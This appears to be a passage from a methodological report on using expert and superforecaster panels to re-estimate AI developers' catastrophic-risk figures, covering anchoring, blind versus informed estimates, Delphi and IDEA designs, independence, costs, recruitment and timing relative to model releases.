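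The supplied baseline may have hidden disagreement among the experts, because those who would have put the chance of success without AI at 5% or 60% all had to start from 25%. Any error in the baseline also carried over into their answers. If the true figure were 10%, the panel's estimate of a 30% to 35% chance with the AI models of the time would be much too high, even if the experts had judged the effect of AI perfectly. The organisers could have checked for disagreement by asking the experts for their own baselines before revealing the 25%.

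Experts' answers don't always stay close to a number supplied in the briefing. In SaferAI's larger study, one expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline. The rest of the briefing can also affect the answers. Murray and colleagues suspect that showing experts all the test exercises at once encouraged them to raise their estimates steadily from the easiest to the hardest.

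They also warn that an expert who reviews a finished set of baseline figures may be drawn towards them. The reviewer who objected to all three falsified figures in their trial evidently resisted this, but this is evidence from only one person. They suggest that several experts could instead build their own models and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

### One question in two formats

The largest change in any of these estimates came from a few examples of rare events. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger described an experiment in which FRI asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks as in its 2022 tournament. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

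FRI then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of eight or ten events with their true probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI figure was 600,000 times lower than before.

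FRI didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, and it changed the examples and the answer format together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But it is hard to believe anything else could have caused so large a fall.

The lower figures aren't necessarily better. When FRI removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low. Someone who means "very unlikely" might write 2% when thinking in percentages and 1 in 30 million after reading about lightning. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

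As of September 2024, FRI had not run this experiment with experts or superforecasters. They would probably change their answers much less, because many had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller, it would still change their estimates by a factor of 600, far more than the factor of eight between the median expert and superforecaster estimates in 2022.

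Researchers can test which format works better by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, was leading a large experiment of this kind. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. Until such results are firm, organisers could at least give each format to half the panel and publish both medians.

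### Whether to show the developer's figure

Hiding a developer's risk estimate from the panel asked to check it keeps the panel's answer independent. If the developer estimates 0.1% and the panel does too, their agreement is evidence for that figure, whereas a panel that had seen the estimate first might agree only because of anchoring.

Showing panellists the developer's own estimate lets them look for mistakes in it. Zvi Mowshowitz could object to particular inputs in Anthropic's estimate for new biological weapons only because he had read them. The developer may also know more than the panel, in which case panellists should move towards its figure.

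Showing panellists the developer's figure can make each of them more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose ten panellists working alone would each typically be wrong by 10 units, with independent errors. Their average would typically be wrong by 10/√10, or 3.2. Now suppose they all see the developer's figure, which is also typically wrong by 10, independently of their errors, and each moves halfway towards it. Each panellist's typical error falls to √(5² + 5²), or 7.1, but the typical error of the average rises to √(5² + 5²/10), or 5.2. The average gets worse because all ten now share half of the developer's error, which averaging does not reduce.

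The organiser could do better by hiding the developer's figure from the panellists and then counting it as an eleventh estimate, which would reduce the typical error to 3.0. But the case for hiding the figure depends on how well informed the developer is. If the developer's typical error were only 2, letting the panellists see its figure and move halfway towards it would reduce the error of the panel's average from 3.2 to 1.9. A developer with a commercial interest in a low figure may also tend to estimate too low, and half of that bias would enter the panel's average.

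Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the same pattern on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. For randomly selected stocks and users, they hid other users' forecasts. Individual forecasts were more accurate on average when users could see others' forecasts, but the average of the forecasts was more accurate when they couldn't. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the site's average beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates and 64% when they couldn't.

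People on Estimize also followed influential users, who were no more accurate than anyone else. Panellists might follow a well-known AI company in the same way. But Estimize users may know something useful about a company that others don't. If panellists have little private knowledge of a new AI model, they lose less by following its developer.

### Estimating before and after disclosure

Organisers can get most of the benefits of both approaches by asking for two estimates:

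1. Panellists read the evidence without the developer's figure and privately record an estimate and their reasons.
2. The organisers reveal the developer's figure and how the developer calculated it.
3. The panellists look for errors and discuss them.
4. Each panellist privately estimates again and explains any change.
5. The organisers publish both sets of estimates next to the developer's figure.

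Da and Huang used a version of this method. As soon as a user made a blind forecast, the site showed the hidden forecasts and let the user revise. The average blind forecast was significantly more accurate than the average revised one for 10 of 13 shares and less accurate for two, with one tie. A regulator should therefore not assume that a panel's second estimate is better because it uses more information. The first estimate is the independent check. The panel's written reasons for the second show whether the developer's argument persuaded people or they merely moved towards the developer's number.

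Panellists may anchor on their own first answer and revise it too little. Liu, Jecmen and Conitzer (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested this in a randomised trial with 108 researchers. The final scores of people who revised an earlier score did not differ significantly from those of a control group. A trial of this size could have missed a small effect, and scoring a paper is easier than estimating a tiny probability. *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, by Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, cites one earlier study in which making a best estimate first led people to give narrower ranges, and another in which it led to wider ones.

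The method works only if the panel hasn't already seen the developer's figure. Panellists may read it in the news once the company publishes it, so the organisers need to collect the first estimates before then. They should also show the panel one piece of information at a time, unlike FRI, which gave its forecasters the laboratory trial's results and one another's predictions together.

### A randomised test of disclosure

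The XPT, LEAP, FRI's biology surveys, the worm survey, SaferAI's two studies and the MIT-led Delphi study did not randomise which panellists saw a developer's risk estimate. An organiser could run such an experiment with one real model and one set of evidence. Each panellist would make a blind estimate, receive one of the following at random, and estimate again.

| What panellists receive | What their revisions would show |
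|---|---|
| Nothing new | How much people change their answers anyway |
| The developer's figure | The pull of the number and of the developer's reputation |
| The developer's reasons, without the figure | The effect of the argument |
| The figure and the reasons | Whether the figure adds anything to the argument |
| A false figure with a flawed calculation | Whether the panel can find an error |

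The false figure is the most useful part of the test, because the main reason to show panellists a developer's estimate is to have them find errors in it. If their own estimates moved as far towards a false figure as towards the real one, disclosure would do more harm than good. The organisers would need to warn everyone in advance that some of the material might be false, and correct the false figure afterwards.

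The blind estimates would also let the test use far fewer people. In FRI's survey about the laboratory trial, the middle half of the forecasts of outbreak risk spanned a factor of 200. With that much spread, comparing single estimates would require about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold shift. Comparing each person's second estimate with their first would remove most of this variation. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, about 40 people per group would be enough. The five groups would then need 200 people in total, and LEAP has more than 300 experts.

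### Who writes the briefing and who holds the evidence

Whoever writes a briefing influences the panel's estimate, even without giving a figure, by choosing which incidents, tests and objections to include. In the worm survey, the people who wrote the background paper also produced one of the estimates later compared with the panel's answers. For SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the hacking exercises with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of Cybench's creators checked them. An organiser could ask the developer and an informed critic to write separate sections of one briefing, or to write separate briefings that each go to half the panel. If the two halves then gave very different estimates, readers would know that the choice of briefing mattered.

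A developer's control over the evidence is harder to deal with. Asking panellists for an estimate before disclosure doesn't help, because their estimates before and after it rely on the same selection of evidence. They can't take account of a failed safety test that nobody has told them about, or a more capable model that exists only inside the company. Access to such material may change the verdict, and METR had some access when it criticised Anthropic's February report.

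Panellists can draw some conclusions from an unpublished test result, but only if they know the test took place. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the developer would publish the result of a test 90% of the time if the model lacked the ability but only 50% of the time if it had it. If they learn that the developer tested the model and published nothing, their estimate should rise to 56% (0.2 × 0.5 divided by (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1)). If they don't know about the test, they will stay at 20%.

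A developer could give the panel's organisers a list of its planned tests before running them, and later explain any result it withheld. If any results are too dangerous to share with the whole panel, a few vetted members could read them and tell the others whether the briefing is fair.

Some of the evidence is outside the developer's control, and some of it isn't held by anyone. Murray and colleagues found that much of the data they wanted on cybercrime wasn't public. Criminals reveal little about their failed attacks, and companies often keep quiet about successful ones to protect their reputations. Google, which also develops AI models, has one of the better collections of incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. A panel that wanted to use it to check Google's risk estimates would have to ask Google for access.

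## Delphi, IDEA and tournament designs compared

The IDEA protocol is probably the best starting point for a panel re-estimating one developer's figure, because it keeps first estimates private, lets panellists clear up misunderstandings and doesn't push them to agree. There is little evidence that it beats Delphi, though, and tournaments have better incentives.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
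| Independence of first estimates | High, because answers are private | High, if all first estimates come before any discussion | High only with a private first stage, as in 2022 |
| Use of discussion | Written summaries from a facilitator | Direct discussion with a facilitator | Optional, and often without a facilitator |
| Incentive to be accurate | Usually none | Usually none | Strong for questions that resolve soon, weak for distant ones |
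| Treatment of disagreement | Rounds may continue until answers converge | No pressure to agree | No pressure to agree |
| Record for auditors | Figures and reasons from every round | Figures from both rounds, but spoken arguments may be lost | Every forecast with its date, but reasons scattered through comments |

The order of questions can make experts' estimates less independent. In SaferAI's pilot, the experts discussed each hacking exercise before estimating the next, so only their first answers about the first exercise were fully independent. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) avoided this by collecting first estimates for every question before anyone saw another person's answers.

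Discussion shows whether people disagree or have only read the question differently. The superforecasters in the worm survey rated criminal teams' willingness to release a worm much higher than its authors did, but the survey had no discussion round, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Halstead and Righetti suggest using Delphi or a similar method next time.

They paid respondents for their time, as did Murray and colleagues in the pilot, so a careless answer earned as much as a careful one. Prediction markets, where people gain money by betting correctly, give some idea of how much incentives improve accuracy. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reviews four projects in which people predicted whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Markets beat simple surveys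 in two of the projects (71% correct against 58%, and 75% against 67%) and tied in the other two. Traders also see one another's prices, so money may not explain the whole difference.

Auditors need panellists' reasons as well as their numbers, but panellists often don't write their reasons down. In Wintle and colleagues' own study, participants explained 84% of their first estimates of whether a finding would hold up, but only 60% of their second. In SaferAI's pilot, the expert who first gave 75% for the easiest exercise left no written reason, and the arguments that divided the two groups were made aloud.

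### Evidence from questions with known answers

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other group methods. In 12 studies, Delphi did better than a simple average of judgments from people who had no contact with one another; it did worse in two and tied in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two.

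If Delphi had no real advantage and the studies were independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The counts are therefore fairly strong evidence that Delphi beats a plain average, but weak evidence that it beats an ordinary meeting. They also don't show how large the advantage was. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, a category that would include IDEA. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are too few validation studies to tell easily which parts of the procedure improve accuracy.

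Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by asking 76 people to estimate 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. They could later check 13 of the quantities. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. Some of the largest gains came from correcting mistakes. One participant had entered 60 starfish per survey tow, apparently after confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover. The participant changed this to 0.6, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

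Group averages improved much less than individual estimates. The median person moved closer to the truth in 67% of revisions, but the median group did so in 52%, hardly better than chance. The groups' uncertainty ranges improved more clearly. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

Wintle and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They put 25 people, mostly psychology students and early-career researchers, into five groups. Each person estimated the probability that each of 25 published findings would replicate. After discussion, 254 of the 625 estimates were better, 121 were worse and 250 were unchanged. The better estimates improved by an average of 13 percentage points and the worse ones worsened by 11, so the average gain across all 625 was about three points. Twenty of the 25 people became more accurate.

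Neither study had a comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

Two other tests of IDEA used geopolitical questions. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, Wintle and colleagues, 2016) reports that IDEA performed well against both a plain average and a prediction market. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* finds that discussion modestly reduced the independence of panellists' errors, but that better group accuracy made up for this.

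In the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, the formula for combining forecasts improved accuracy more than three times as much as teamwork did. An organiser may therefore gain more from choosing a good formula than from improving discussion among forecasters, at least on questions where formulas can be tested against past outcomes.

### How far the results carry over to rare events

The benefit of correcting mistakes should carry over well to estimates of AI risk. A panellist can confuse a yearly risk with a risk per decade as easily as they can confuse a starfish count with coral cover, and a facilitator can spot either error without knowing the true answer.

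The accuracy figures apply less well to catastrophic risk. The average forecast of Wintle and colleagues' groups was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. A panel that gave every possible catastrophe a 1% chance would probably score higher on this measure, even if the true chances were 0.01% or 10%.

Good results in one field don't guarantee good results in another. Wintle and colleagues cite a project on preclinical cancer research in which 73% of the experts' forecasts predicted that a finding would hold up, but none of the five findings did. Five findings is a small sample, but the experts were forecasting an ordinary scientific question in their own field, which should be easier than forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

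Methods designed for ordinary quantities can also fail when the numbers are very small. To compare ranges from people with different levels of confidence, Hemming and colleagues stretched or shrank every range to 80% confidence. Suppose a panellist's best estimate of a risk is 2%, with a range of 0.2% to 5% and 60% confidence. The method multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which puts the lower end at −0.4%. Hemming and colleagues cut impossible values off at the limit, which here would be zero, although the panellist never suggested the risk might be zero. The best estimate is 10 times the lower end, and stretching this ratio instead of the difference gives a new lower end of 2%/10^(80/60), or about 0.09%.

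### Whether agreement means accuracy

Panellists may agree after a discussion because they learned something or because they followed one another. SaferAI's pilot shows that agreement within a group can be weak evidence that its estimate is accurate. On the exercise that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, discussion narrowed the range of answers from 20 percentage points to 10 in group A and from 5 to 1 in group B, but the gap between the groups' averages fell only from 16 points to 14. On the four-hour exercise, group A's range shrank from 20 points to 5 while its average rose from 52% to 58%, further from group B's final average of 33%.

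Both groups had the same materials and question but converged on different answers, so they can't both be right. If the organisers had run only group A, its narrow range would have looked like confidence. Lorenz and Fritz describe such differences between panels as well documented in elicitation studies.

Agreement also depends on how organisers measure it. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of three rating scales in which the nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least. An organiser who stops when a panel reaches consensus could therefore stop earlier or later depending on the scale.

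Conformity reduces the value of a large panel because the members' errors no longer cancel. If *n* people are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

people with independent errors. Ten people with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent people, and no number of people with that correlation is worth more than two.

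Panellists can share errors without talking to each other. On the reef questions, even before the discussion, the average estimate of all 58 people was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. They may all have relied on the same past data, and keeping panellists apart would not remove an error of that kind.

Results from the panels on AI risk suggest that evidence changes forecasters' minds more than argument does. Superforecasters and experts remained far apart after months of debate in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters who learned the results of Active Site's laboratory trial moved closer together, though conformity may explain part of that shift.

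Organisers can investigate why estimates change by asking panellists to explain each revision. Panellists have a good reason to revise if they misread the question or learned of a new test result. A panellist whose only reason is that others gave higher figures adds no information, and if many revisions are like this, organisers should give more weight to the first estimates. The explanations may also help identify better forecasters. Wintle and colleagues found that people who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate, though they treat this result as provisional.

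### Reporting a panel that disagrees

According to Hemming and colleagues, policies of the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change call for consensus when groups give judgements but offer little advice on how to reach it. A panel on AI risk that was required to reach consensus would probably produce a compromise that few members believed.

A formula can produce such a figure too, as the average for the hardest exercise in SaferAI's pilot showed. The median can be just as misleading. Suppose every superforecaster puts a risk at 0.1% and every domain expert puts it at 5%. A panel of 11 superforecasters and nine experts has a median of 0.1%. Replacing two of the superforecasters with experts raises the median to 5%, a 50-fold increase, although nobody has changed their estimate.

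In the 2022 tournament, about three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answered the questions about AI. A single median for everyone would therefore have been close to the superforecasters' figure, so FRI was right to report the groups separately. Halstead and Righetti warn that when experts disagree deeply, single numbers can mislead and people tend to give them too much weight. They recommend adding ranges and verbal descriptions of confidence.

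A useful report gives the median for each type of panellist, the range of the middle half of answers and the full range. It should also state how many panellists gave a higher figure than the developer, which is what readers of a re-estimate most want to know.

Many IDEA studies average the ends of panellists' ranges, but organisers shouldn't do this when the panel is divided. If one person thinks a risk is between 1% and 3% and another thinks it is between 12% and 20%, the averaged range runs from 6.5% to 11.5%, which overlaps with neither person's range. It makes them look moderately uncertain about the same figure. Publishing each range separately shows that both people are fairly certain but disagree.

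### An illustrative procedure for one figure

This example combines the strongest parts of the three designs. Its numbers are invented, and no organiser has tested this exact procedure. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.01% chance that, within a year of a model's release, someone will use it in an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

1. The organisers define the attack, the period, the terms of release and what counts as using the model. They try the wording on a few outsiders and fix whatever confuses them.
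2. They recruit 12 domain experts and 12 superforecasters with no stake in the developer, and randomly divide each type between two groups. Hemming and colleagues recommend starting with 10 to 12 people per group because some will drop out.
3. Without seeing the developer's figure, each panellist privately answers IDEA's four questions and gives written reasons. Panellists also forecast several related events that will resolve within a year, with cash prizes for accuracy.
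4. The two groups discuss their anonymous answers separately, in writing or on a recorded call. A facilitator starts with the highest and lowest answers and checks for misreadings.
5. Panellists privately estimate again and explain any change. Only then do the organisers reveal the developer's figure and calculation, and collect a third estimate.
6. The organisers publish all three sets of anonymous estimates with the reasons, and later the scores on the short-range questions.

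Suppose 18 people finish. The organisers might report that before seeing the developer's figure, the median superforecaster gave 0.02% and the median expert 0.1%, that the middle half of all answers ran from 0.01% to 0.3%, and that 13 of the 18 gave a higher figure than the developer. If the two discussion groups also had similar medians, conformity within a group would be less likely to explain the result. If one group's median were ten times the other's, the organisers should publish both medians and look in the written reasons for the argument that separated the groups.

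## What panels cost and how long they take

A small panel's fees come to between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars, but the whole project can cost more than $100,000, and the results often appear more than six months after the panelists first answer. The money is trivial for a leading developer (OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year by July 2026), but independent experts and time are much scarcer.

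### Fees and project budgets

In SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues paid each expert who could accept money $200 for a two-hour workshop. Nine people attended, so the fees came to at most $1,800. Halstead and Righetti paid participants in the worm survey an average of about $700 each, or roughly $15,000 for the 21 people in the first wave. Neither total includes the organisers' time.

The call for participants in the 2022 tournament, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered each person $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. At those rates, 169 people would cost between $338,000 and about $1.7 million. The organisers also promised ten $2,000 prizes to people who filled in the sign-up survey, with better odds for those who forecast well.

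The minimum payment of $2,000 for 36 to 48 hours of work comes to $42 to $56 an hour. Lorenz and Fritz say experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Specialists who join a tournament for much less than their usual rate probably have another reason to take part, such as a strong interest in catastrophic risk, so low pay may add to the self-selection in these panels.

Grants give a better idea of the full cost. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* (2023) records $150,000 for the 2023 project between sceptics and worried experts, or about $6,800 for each of the 22 participants. If the median hours in each group were typical, participants spent about 1,200 hours in total. The grant, which also covered the organisers' work, then comes to roughly $120 per participant hour.

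Two commercial contracts cost slightly less. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy agreed to pay the forecasting organisation Swift Centre $116,707 for forecasts about alternative proteins, according to Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre — Alternative Protein Forecasting*. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists a $121,124 contract for a tournament on AI development. Neither project was about catastrophes, but both needed forecasters and carefully written questions. Alexander puts the price of a team of superforecasters much lower, at "thousands of dollars", and says hiring one takes weeks. Those estimates may be realistic for a few questions put to an existing team.

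Panels are still cheap compared with experiments. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which would pay for about a dozen panel projects like the one in 2023.

### How the workload grows

The number of estimates a study needs is the product of the numbers of experts, rounds, risk factors, capability levels and scenarios. In SaferAI's larger study, each expert had 50 estimates to make per round, one for each of ten risk factors at each of five capability levels. Nine experts answering over two rounds would give up to 900 estimates for one ransomware scenario. Each estimate had four numbers and a written reason, so the experts could give up to 3,600 numbers.

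Leaving out the steps that attackers usually complete reduced the workload, but nine scenarios of the same size would still have needed up to 8,100 estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore had AI models estimate eight of the nine scenarios.

The pilot allowed seven and a half minutes for a first estimate and two and a half for a revision. At that pace, an expert would take about six hours to make 50 estimates in the first round and two hours to revise them in the second. Nine experts would spend 75 hours, which at $300 an hour would cost $22,500 for one scenario and about $200,000 for nine. These figures are probably too low, because the pilot asked for one number per exercise instead of four. The experts in the larger study also had to fit the work around their jobs, and Murray and colleagues say the process takes "weeks or months".

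An organiser could cut the 50 estimates to 30 by asking about three levels of AI ability instead of five, then fit a curve through the answers to fill the gaps. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues fitted such a curve through their five exercises. With fewer points, though, the curve could miss a level at which the risk suddenly jumps. But Lorenz and Fritz note that the quality of people's estimates falls in long sessions, so asking more questions can also reduce accuracy.

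NUREG-1150, a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, used several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. An assessment that takes years can still be useful for a nuclear plant, which runs for decades without changing much. An AI model may have a successor within months, so an assessment that slow could be out of date before it is finished.

### How many experts agree to take part

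Organisers usually have to approach many more people than they need.

| Study | People approached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Worm survey, first wave | 33, including superforecasters | 21 answered (64%) |
| SaferAI's pilot | 20 | 11 accepted (55%) and 7 answered every question (35%) |
| SaferAI's larger study | 43 | 9 accepted (21%) |
| MIT-led Delphi study | 826 with trackable invitations | 163 completed the survey (20%) |
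| FRI's 2025 biology panel | About 1,500 experts | 46 finished (3%) |

The amount of work explains only part of the difference in response rates. The biology panel required 5 to 15 hours of work, probably less than SaferAI's larger study, but had a much lower response rate. How organisers choose whom to invite may matter more. Halstead and Righetti invited experts who were available and easy to reach, while Murray and colleagues invited people with an established record in cybersecurity or experience of similar studies.

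An organiser who wants 12 experts would have to approach about 57 people if 21% accept, or about 400 if 3% do. Keeping experts is also difficult. Half as many answered the worm survey's second wave as its first, and experts left the 2022 tournament at a much higher rate than superforecasters. A panel that started with 24 experts and lost half its remaining members after each wave would have three left in the fourth.

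### Experts without ties to developers

A panel that checks a developer's estimate should also exclude people with a stake in that developer, but these are often the people who know its models best. Outside testers usually need the developer's permission to see a model before its release, and may depend on the developer for future access. If the panel excluded everyone who had any contact with the company, the remaining experts would know an unreleased model only from documents.

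The pool is small enough that some people help with several studies. Omer Nevo, of the AI security company Irregular, co-wrote SaferAI's larger study, and Halstead and Righetti also thank him for reviewing or discussing their worm report. Sharing advisers makes agreement between two studies weaker evidence that either is right, though there is nothing improper about it.

A single study can use experts in several roles. Murray and colleagues consulted four experts to choose their scenarios, had an expert review each of the nine baseline models, recruited nine experts to make estimates, and asked one to check the AI models' answers. If each role went to a different person, the study would need 23 experts.

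Superforecasters are easier to recruit independently than experts because organisers select them by their past scores. Halstead and Righetti say the possible biases in their expert sample don't apply to recruiting superforecasters. But superforecasters can't replace people who know how a virus or an exploit works.

As a compromise, the organisers could bar the developer's employees, shareholders and paid contractors from giving estimates but let them answer the panel's technical questions. The organisers could also publish any ties the other panellists have. They should apply the same rule to employees of rival AI companies, who might gain if the panel's estimate delayed a competitor's model.

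The source of a panel's funding also matters. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists $10,080,000 over three years for FRI, and its *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* lists another $6,305,675. These grants make FRI less dependent on AI companies. But Open Philanthropy treats potential risks from advanced AI as a priority, so a sceptic could question whether FRI's largest known funder is neutral about how large those risks are.

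### Panels and the pace of releases

According to Lorenz and Fritz, a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, including preparation and analysis. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic alone announced Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Opus 5, then Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A panel that started work on Mythos Preview in April would have finished in July or August, after at least one newer model had come out.

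Published panels have often taken longer than four months.

| Panel | Answers collected | Results published | New model in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's 2025 biology panel | December 2024 to February 2025 | July 2025 | o3, which met the main condition by April |
| Worm survey | July 2025 to January 2026, in two waves | 2026, after Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, announced in April |
| MIT-led Delphi study | September to November 2025 | June 2026 | Mythos Preview |
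| AIRO | 10 September 2026 | 11 September 2026 | None |

In the biology and MIT-led studies, the organisers took longer to publish the results than to collect the answers. The MIT-led panel held its final round in November 2025, but one of the researchers, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, didn't announce the results until 11 June 2026. Publishing the medians within a week and the full analysis later would have saved more time than shortening the rounds. Faster publication could introduce mistakes, but a long delay doesn't guarantee accuracy. FRI published its first LEAP report about five months after the panel started and still had to correct how it described the forecasts of rapid progress.

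Not every release needs a new panel. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as its predecessor on the virology test, so a panel that had just estimated the older model's biological risk would have had little reason to repeat the assessment. A Delphi panel could also keep up with Anthropic's risk reports, which are three to six months apart, if it started early enough.

Using panels to assess every model release would quickly use up the supply of experts. If three developers each launched eight models a year and a panel of 12 experts assessed each one, there would be 288 places to fill every year. That is nearly the number of experts in LEAP, many of whom couldn't judge a biological or cyber risk in detail.

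### Faster methods and what they give up

A standing panel avoids recruiting from scratch for every question. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, or about $45,000 a month, for a panel of AI experts like LEAP. FRI may also have used other money for LEAP, so the full cost could be higher. LEAP's ninth wave collected answers in about three weeks. At that pace, the three successive estimates outlined for a single developer's figure would take about nine weeks, not counting preparation or analysis.

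Organisers of a standing panel have to choose members before they know which questions they will ask. A panel recruited to forecast AI progress may have nobody who can judge a new method of making a toxin. Members can also take jobs at AI companies during their term, so organisers would need to check for ties before each wave, not just at recruitment.

Organisers can save more time by asking the panel for forecasts conditional on possible test results before a model exists. A developer can then look up the relevant forecast on the day it runs the test. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters used this approach to estimate how much AI that automates its own research would speed up progress and affect society, given several hypothetical test results.

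Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Red Line Evaluations* lists $125,000 for a three-month project to define and forecast tests of advanced AI systems. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations* (2024) lists a further $358,850 for similar work on "tripwire" tests, whose results could serve as a warning of danger. This preparation doesn't have to delay a release, because the panel can finish it beforehand.

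The panel can prepare only a few such questions, because the number of possible combinations of results grows quickly with the number of tests. Three pass-or-fail tests have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. Alexander points out that it would be crazy to ask people for that many forecasts, but that an AI system could produce them with slightly more computing. Organisers using human panellists therefore have to guess which tests will matter, and a model may turn out to be dangerous in a way that none of the chosen tests measures. The answers also go out of date as defences and rival models change, so the panel would have to revisit them, perhaps once a year.

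AI panels are the fastest option. Lorenz and Fritz say theirs cut the time for an elicitation from months to minutes. They can also rerun the panel without one piece of evidence to see its effect on the estimate, or ask each question in a fresh session so that earlier answers have no influence. Researchers can't do this with the same human experts, who remember what they have already read and estimated.

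AI panels are fast, but doubts remain about their independence from developers and their accuracy on conditional and long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs AIRO, calls automated forecasting a "supplement to human elicitation".

An organiser could use an AI panel to decide when to consult a human one. The human panel might meet twice a year, and again whenever the AI panel's estimate doubled or a new model met one of the prepared conditions. The AI panel could miss a new danger, so any human panellist should also be able to call a meeting.
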